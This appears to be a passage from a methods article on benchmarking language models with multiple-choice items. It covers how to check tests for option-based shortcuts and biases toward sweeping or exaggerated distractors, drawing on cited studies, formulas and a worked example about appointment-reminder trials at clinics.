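If the account is right, familiarity, common wording, elaborate style and authorship would probably influence the model while it evaluates each option. A plain preference for length could too, but these models read from left to right, so at the end of option A they can't yet compare its length with that of the others. A preference for the option that stands out, or for the least wrong one, would have to take effect at least partly after the last option. A preference for a particular letter would take effect when the model turns its choice into a letter. Wong and colleagues did not test any of these biases. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may instead compare the options in that text.

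The probes would also help explain why a model picks the sweeping option in the clinic item. If the model's activity after the last option already indicates the sweeping claim, something about the claim's content or its place in the list led the model to choose it. If the activity indicates the correct answer but the model still gives the letter of the sweeping option, the error probably arose in matching the choice to a letter, rather than because the claim was broad.

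## How to check a test for these biases and reduce them

Once readers have confirmed that every distractor is wrong, a tester has to find out whether models pick sweeping or exaggerated options because of what those options claim. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most laborious. The order matters because a flaw such as the correct answer always being the longest would distort every later measurement.

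| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the source | Correct answers that the options give away | Cues that a model would learn only through training |
| Compare length and style by type | Wrong options that look different from correct ones | Differences that nobody thought to measure |
| Change the order of the options | Choices that depend on position | Preferences that are the same in every position |
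| Make the broad option correct in half the items | A preference for broad options | Which property of those options attracts the model |
| Remove the correct answer or add many options | Choices that the model makes only by comparison | The reason for the choice |
| Ask for a free answer | The mistake a model makes without options | Preferences that appear only when there are options |

### Hide the source

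A model that finds the correct answer without the question or the source must be using something in the options. *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this options-only test for questions about matching idioms across languages. In one question, the Chinese idiom describes someone who kills without blinking. The correct English option is "fish-blooded", and the distractors are "kill without blinking an eye", "bat an eyelash" and "have a heart of gold".

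A model that saw only the options picked the correct one 35.7% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 33.3% expected by chance ($\chi^2 = 2.94$, p = 0.23). Chance was 33.3% rather than 25% because Ye and colleagues left out the literal translations, which are not idioms and would stand out.

This is reasonable evidence against a large leak, but the check could miss a small one. On 200 items, for example, a score of 36% has a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 43%. The check also leaves out the distractors that usually drew the most errors in the full test. When the target language was neither Chinese nor English, literal translations accounted for 77% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors.

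*SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger leak in the first draft of its test, which asks about videos of surgery. The correct answers came from surgeons' narration, while a language model wrote the distractors, which were shorter and vaguer. A Qwen model that saw the question and options but no video scored 57.7%, against 25% by chance. After training on questions and options alone, it scored 81.8%. Some of that accuracy comes from medical knowledge, because the model could still read the question.

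In a test of exaggeration, the tester should also count how often a model picks each wrong option without seeing the passage. If the model picks "Missed appointments fall at every clinic that sends reminders" as often without the clinic passage as with it, misreading the passage can't be the reason for that choice.

A high options-only score doesn't always mean a test is flawed, because a model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options. In one recycling question, the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and answer it properly. *BenchMarker* separates these cases by having three models answer from the options and guess the missing question. Another model then judges whether the guess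 matches the real question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, options-only accuracy was 83%, but only 6% of the items had a shortcut by this stricter standard.

That allowance suits questions about general knowledge better than questions about a passage. A model could guess the stem of the clinic item and then pick the most modest claim because modest claims are usually safe. It would have understood the question but answered it without reading the passage.

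### Match length and style

To repair their distractors, Perez and colleagues gave three language models the correct answers to similar questions as examples of style. They then drew each question's distractors at random from the three models' suggestions, so that the habits of one model would not mark an option as wrong. For comparison, they also tried using correct answers to other questions as distractors. The table shows the Qwen model's scores without the video, where chance is 25%:

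| Distractors | Before training | After training on questions and options |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 57.7% | 81.8% |
| Correct answers to other questions | 55.6% | 69.9% |
| Rewritten to match the correct answers | 40.1% | 78.9% |

Rewriting the options to match in style helped a great deal against the untrained model but hardly at all against the trained one. Borrowed answers showed the opposite pattern. They are correct answers to other questions, so their style reveals less about which option is right, but many probably don't fit the question and are easy to rule out. Testing only the untrained model would have made the rewritten options seem much safer than they were. The idiom check didn't use a trained guesser either, so its reassuring result could also overstate how safe the options are.

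Perez and colleagues then asked several guessers each question five times without the video, and dropped the question if any guesser was right at least three times. This removed 62.2% of the 161,667 training questions they checked. For the final test of 340 questions, they also redrew the distractors until a trained Qwen model failed. The redrawing lowered the blind score of one trained Qwen model from 36.5% to 21.4%, but the score of a Gemma model not used in the filtering stayed at about 23%. Filtering against one model seems mainly to remove the cues that models in its family use.

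Filtering can also distort a measurement of which options models prefer. Suppose the correct answer is always the narrow option, and a model guessing without the passage sometimes picks the sweeping one. The filter drops the items where that model picks the narrow option and keeps those where it picks the sweeping one. Similar models will then appear to favour sweeping options more than they did on the original items. Measuring preferences before filtering, or on new items, avoids this problem.

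A tester can begin checking the clinic test by comparing how many words, hedges and numbers each type of option contains on average. Length alone can change which options models pick, so the test should not offer a type that averages twelve words alongside one that averages seven.

### Change the order

The position of the correct answer can have a large effect on scores. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when the correct answers were in the positions it was least likely to choose.

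Their method, SCOPE, first measures a model's taste for each position with thousands of empty prompts, which ask it to choose between random letters without any question. If the model picks position $i$ with probability $p_i$, SCOPE places the correct answer there with probability:

$$q_i = \frac{1/p_i}{\sum_j 1/p_j}$$

Suppose a model picks the four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. SCOPE then puts the correct answer in them 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time. A model that chose only by position would be right with probability:

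$$\sum_i p_i q_i = \frac{n}{\sum_j 1/p_j} = \frac{4}{20.8} \approx 19\%$$

Ordinary shuffling already makes lucky guesses equally likely for every model, which is the purpose Jeong and colleagues give for SCOPE. If the correct answer is equally likely to be in each position, a model that chooses only by position scores $1/n$ on average, or 25% with four options, whichever positions it favours. SCOPE lowers that score below 25%, and lowers it more for models with stronger position bias, so it penalises the bias as well as removing the advantage.

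It also matters which options are next to each other. Claude 3 Haiku chose the distractor most similar to the correct answer 42.2% of the time, which must be a share of its errors because it got 67.8% of the questions right. When the researchers kept that distractor away from the correct answer, the figure fell to 33.4%, almost exactly chance, while accuracy barely changed. A tester who used only the original layout could have concluded that the model preferred deep distractors. This result comes from one older model, but it is a good reason to control the layout before comparing distractor types.

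SCOPE deliberately places the most similar distractor far from the correct answer. That makes it a poor choice for measuring which type of distractor a model prefers, because it treats one type differently from the rest. Moving the whole list along by one place at a time has a weakness as well, since it mostly keeps the same neighbours together. For four options, these orders avoid both problems:

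| Version | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Surface | Exaggerated | Abstract |
| 2 | Surface | Abstract | Correct | Exaggerated |
| 3 | Abstract | Exaggerated | Surface | Correct |
| 4 | Exaggerated | Correct | Abstract | Surface |

Across the four versions, each option appears once in every position and once directly after each of the other options. Averaging a model's choices over the versions cancels any simple effect of position or of the preceding option. It doesn't cancel a preference for long or familiar options, because an option's length and familiarity stay the same wherever it appears.

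### Make the broad option correct half the time

To separate a preference for breadth from ignorance, a test needs items in which the broad option is correct. The tester can write two passages for the same pair of options. In the first, two of a city's ten clinics send reminders, and missed appointments fall at both. In the second, all ten clinics send reminders, and missed appointments fall at every one. The stem is "Which statement gives the full result of the trial?", and the options are:

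- **Narrow:** Missed appointments fell at two clinics.
- **Broad:** Missed appointments fell at ten clinics.

The test writer has to ask for the full result in the stem because the narrow statement is also true of the second trial. The options are the same length and differ by one word. A model that ignored the passage would score 50%, because whichever option it picked would be correct for one passage and wrong for the other.

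Suppose a model gives these answers:

| Correct option | Picks broad | Picks narrow | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Narrow | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 65% | 35% | 75% |

Its accuracy is 75%, and it picks the broad option 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a model with no preference. If $a_B$ is the accuracy when the broad option is correct and $a_N$ the accuracy when the narrow one is, then:

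$$P(\text{picks broad}) = \frac{a_B + (1 - a_N)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_B - a_N}{2}$$

With 100 different items of each kind, the 95% interval for the 65% runs from about 59% to 71%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A test with only one kind of item would not have revealed the preference, because it would have shown only an accuracy of 90% for the first kind or 60% for the second.

The percentage understates the preference of accurate models. A model that scores 98% when the broad option is correct and 92% when the narrow one is picks the broad option only 53% of the time. The choice model from earlier gives a fairer comparison. Here $G$ is 1 for the broad option and 0 for the narrow one, and with two options of equal length and strength:

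$$\beta_G = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{a_B}{1 - a_B} - \ln\frac{a_N}{1 - a_N}\right]$$

Breadth multiplies an option's odds by about 2.5 for the first model ($\beta_G$ = 0.90) and by about 2.1 for the more accurate one ($\beta_G$ = 0.72). The two preferences are similar in strength, but the second model's preference affects fewer answers because that model can usually identify the correct option.

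This design alone can't distinguish a preference from a difference in difficulty between the passages. A model with no preference would also score 90% on the second passage and 60% on the first if it understood them 80% and 20% of the time and otherwise guessed evenly. A tester can check for this by asking an open question about each passage, such as "At how many clinics did missed appointments fall?" If the free answers are equally accurate for both passages, difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

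The design also does not identify what makes the broad option attractive. A model that tends to choose options containing the word "ten" would produce the same table. Using many pairs, with different numbers and topics, makes it less likely that such incidental preferences will all favor the same kind of option.

Vaguer options need their own pairs of passages. One passage could report that missed appointments fell, and the other could report only that attendance changed. "Attendance changed" would be the best answer for the second passage because that passage doesn't support anything more precise.

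Strength works in the same way, using the earlier pair of passages with the options "a quarter" and "a half". Suppose a model scores 85% when "a half" is correct and 75% when "a quarter" is. Its accuracy is 80%, and it picks the stronger claim 55% of the time:

$$\frac{85\% + 25\%}{2} = 55\%$$

With 100 items of each kind, the interval runs from just under 50% to just over 60%, so this result could still be due to chance. A tester who found both results could report a preference for breadth but not for strength. Combining the two in the test would hide this difference.

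### Take the correct answer away

Replacing the correct answer with "None of the above", as in the altered fable test, shows whether a model will reject the broad option. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) automates this for existing benchmarks. It replaces one option at random, so "None of the above" is sometimes correct and sometimes a distractor.

Across 18 open models, average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. Rankings also changed, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from two points behind the much larger Llama 3.1 70B to twelve points behind. GPT-4o, using step-by-step reasoning, lost 3.9 points on harder knowledge questions.

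Elhady and colleagues argue that noticing a missing answer takes more reasoning than recognising one that is there. But much of the drop in scores could come from models avoiding "None of the above". On four-option items, a model that never chose it would fail every item whose correct answer had been removed, or about a quarter of the test. A score of 70.8% would then fall to about 53%, or slightly more, because the other items have one fewer distractor. The actual average was not far above that, although some of the benchmarks have more than four options. To separate avoidance from poor reasoning, the tester should report how often a model picks "None of the above" when it is correct and when it is not.

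The procedure also can't handle items in which one true option is better than another. Removing the best answer makes the second best correct, so "None of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such items, about 20% of MMLU, and left them unchanged. Items that pair a precise answer with a vaguer true one belong to this group, so the method works for sweeping and exaggerated options but not for vaguer ones.

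### Add many more options

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, lengthened the list instead. Their models had to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among up to 99 correct sentences. The researchers used 30 faulty sentences and tested each 1,000 times at every list length, with new distractors and a new order each time. These are the results with the full range of distractors:

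| Model | 4 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% |

Guessing is less useful with 100 options, so Lee and Son corrected accuracy $A$ for chance:

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{A - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of options. EXAONE's corrected score still fell from 74.9% to 13.1%, so the loss of lucky guesses explains little of the drop. Lee and Son conclude that short lists of options overstate what models can do.

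Another explanation is that a long list gives a model many more chances to go wrong. Suppose every distractor had the same small chance of misleading the model, independently of the others. If that chance were 0.9%, accuracy would be 97.3% with three distractors and about 40% with 99. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 97.3% with four options, but it did much better than 40% with a hundred. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply on a long list even if the score on the short list was accurate.

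Some models also defaulted to certain positions. HyperCLOVAX-Think chose one of the first ten sentences about 63% of the time, although the faulty sentence was among them only about 10% of the time. In a test with labelled distractors, this bias would hide any preference among the types.

Long lists of options work for spelling because a tester can collect any number of correct sentences. But nobody could write 99 wrong conclusions about two clinics without repeating some in other words. For testing abstract and exaggerated options, it would be better to write more items with few options each.

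### Remove the options

Asking for a free answer removes everything that options can give away. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared free answers with several kinds of multiple choice, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's o3. For a question with $k$ options, they measured how much a model gains from the options as:

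$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)$$

Here $A_{MC}$ is the multiple-choice accuracy and $A_{FT}$ the free-answer accuracy. The formula is easier to follow in another form:

$$E = A_{MC} - \left[A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the score of a model that answers what it can and guesses the rest. A model that scores 60% without seeing the options should score 70% with four options. If it scores 82%, the options have raised its score by 12 points more than guessing would.

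When models reasoned before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good indicator of their free-response scores. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-response scores. A model that sees the options can test each one against the question, eliminate unlikely ones, or pick the one closest to its own wrong answer. Raman and colleagues accounted for that last strategy and found that reasoning models still gained substantially from seeing the options.

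"None of the above" reduced the gain, but harder distractors did not reliably reduce it, and with some models they increased it. Perhaps a longer list of plausible options contains more information about what the answer should look like. A tester therefore can't assume that tempting distractors that are sweeping or exaggerated will make a model rely on the passage.

Hiding the options until the model has finished reasoning is a useful compromise, but only for models that can then reply with a single letter, because reasoning models start reasoning again once the options appear. Free answers can be hard to mark. The researchers needed answers that a program could mark, mainly numbers and short phrases, so they kept only 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A person or another model would have to judge how much a free answer about the clinic trial overclaims.

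*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) proposes two other formats from education. In one, the model picks an option and explains why. In the other, elimination scoring, it crosses out options until it is unsure. Elimination scoring works well for options that make sweeping claims, because it shows whether the model rejects such an option or only ranks it second. Explanations are less dependable, since models can give reasons that did not lead to their choice.

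### The chosen option and the real mistake

According to the summary published with the 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model chooses is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made. This problem affects every count of errors by type, but the summary doesn't give its rate.

In the clinic item, for example, missed appointments fall from 20% to 15%. A model might calculate 15/20 = 75% and mistake the share of missed appointments that remained for the size of the fall. It would then pick "Missed appointments fell by at least half at the two clinics", and the tester would record an exaggeration even though the cause was an arithmetic error.

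Even the paired passages can mislead here. With a fall from 20% to 10%, the same slip gives 50%, which happens to be correct. If the options are "a quarter" and "a half", the model would therefore lean towards "a half" in both versions and appear to favour strong claims. A third passage, with a fall from 20% to 5%, would expose the slip, because the model would calculate a quarter when the correct answer is three-quarters, and its error would point towards the weaker claim.

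Counts by distractor type are still a valid record of which answers models choose, whatever the cause. They are much weaker evidence of what went wrong in the model's reasoning, and so of how to fix it.

A tester can estimate how often the chosen options reflect mistakes the model makes without them by collecting free answers to the same items in a separate run. Readers who have not seen the chosen options then label the mistake in each free answer. Suppose a model picks exaggerated options on 50 items, and its free answers to those items exaggerate 20 times, contain another mistake 18 times and are correct 12 times. Only 40% of the choices would then match the type of mistake in the free answers. On the 12 items with correct free answers, the options may have caused the error, so their wording is worth rechecking.

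A model's free answers vary from run to run, so some mismatches between them and its multiple-choice answers will be noise. Repeating the free-answer run shows how often the model makes the same mistakes again, which sets a limit on how often those mistakes could match its multiple-choice answers.

### Repairs that add new flaws

*BenchMarker* checked up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. It looked for shortcuts, items that were already online, and breaches of the 19 item-writing rules. In seven of the benchmarks, more than 90% of the items broke at least two rules. Items from student exams broke far fewer rules, but more of these items were already online.

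Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the flawed items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random moved each model by only one place.

The study also examined repairs that other researchers had made:

| Repair | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
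| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Models found the test harder | Items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and items with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22% |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, and items with uneven option lengths from 52% to 43% | Items with inconsistent grammar rose from 68% to 79% |

One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an atomic number changes. The correct answer is "zero", and a model-written distractor is "does not change". Models did worse on the new version partly because they had to choose between two correct answers. A tester who had labelled "does not change" as vague would have counted each choice of it as evidence that models prefer abstract options.

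Language models did not repair items reliably either. The researchers gave three models items from TruthfulQA, along with a list of each item's flaws, and asked for corrected versions. The share of items with two or more flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten items had a new flaw.

These figures come from language models acting as judges. On benchmark items, the best single judge of writing flaws reached a kappa of only 0.53 with human labels. That agreement is good enough to compare whole benchmarks but not to delete items without a human check. A tester should also decide in advance which rules to waive, such as those against absolute terms and "None of the above".

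The earlier checks need to be repeated after every repair. Shortening the correct answers, for instance, may remove the qualification that made them correct, and only rereading them would reveal the error.

### What to publish

Balepur and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers record the errors they found in their data and how they fixed them. For a test of abstract or exaggerated options, other researchers would also need:

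- **The items:** every option with its type, who or what wrote it, and how often independent readers agreed that it was wrong.
- **The form of the options:** the average length of each type, and how often hedges and absolute words appear in it.
- **Scores without the source:** accuracy and choices by type, for at least one guesser trained on the options and one from a model family that played no part in filtering.
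- **The running of the test:** the exact model versions, the prompt, the orders of the options, whether the model reasoned before or after seeing them, and how the tester read its answer.
- **The choices:** each model's answer to each item in every order, with the number of times each type was on offer.
- **The two accuracies:** one for items where the broad or strong option is correct and one for items where it is not, with intervals that treat each item as one unit.
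- **Free answers:** scores on a sample of the same items, and how often the mistakes matched the options that the model chose.
- **Removed and rewritten items:** the reason for each change, and the results of the checks before and after.

Researchers should report scores corrected by a method such as PopDebias alongside the raw scores, so that others can check whether the correction itself revealed answers.
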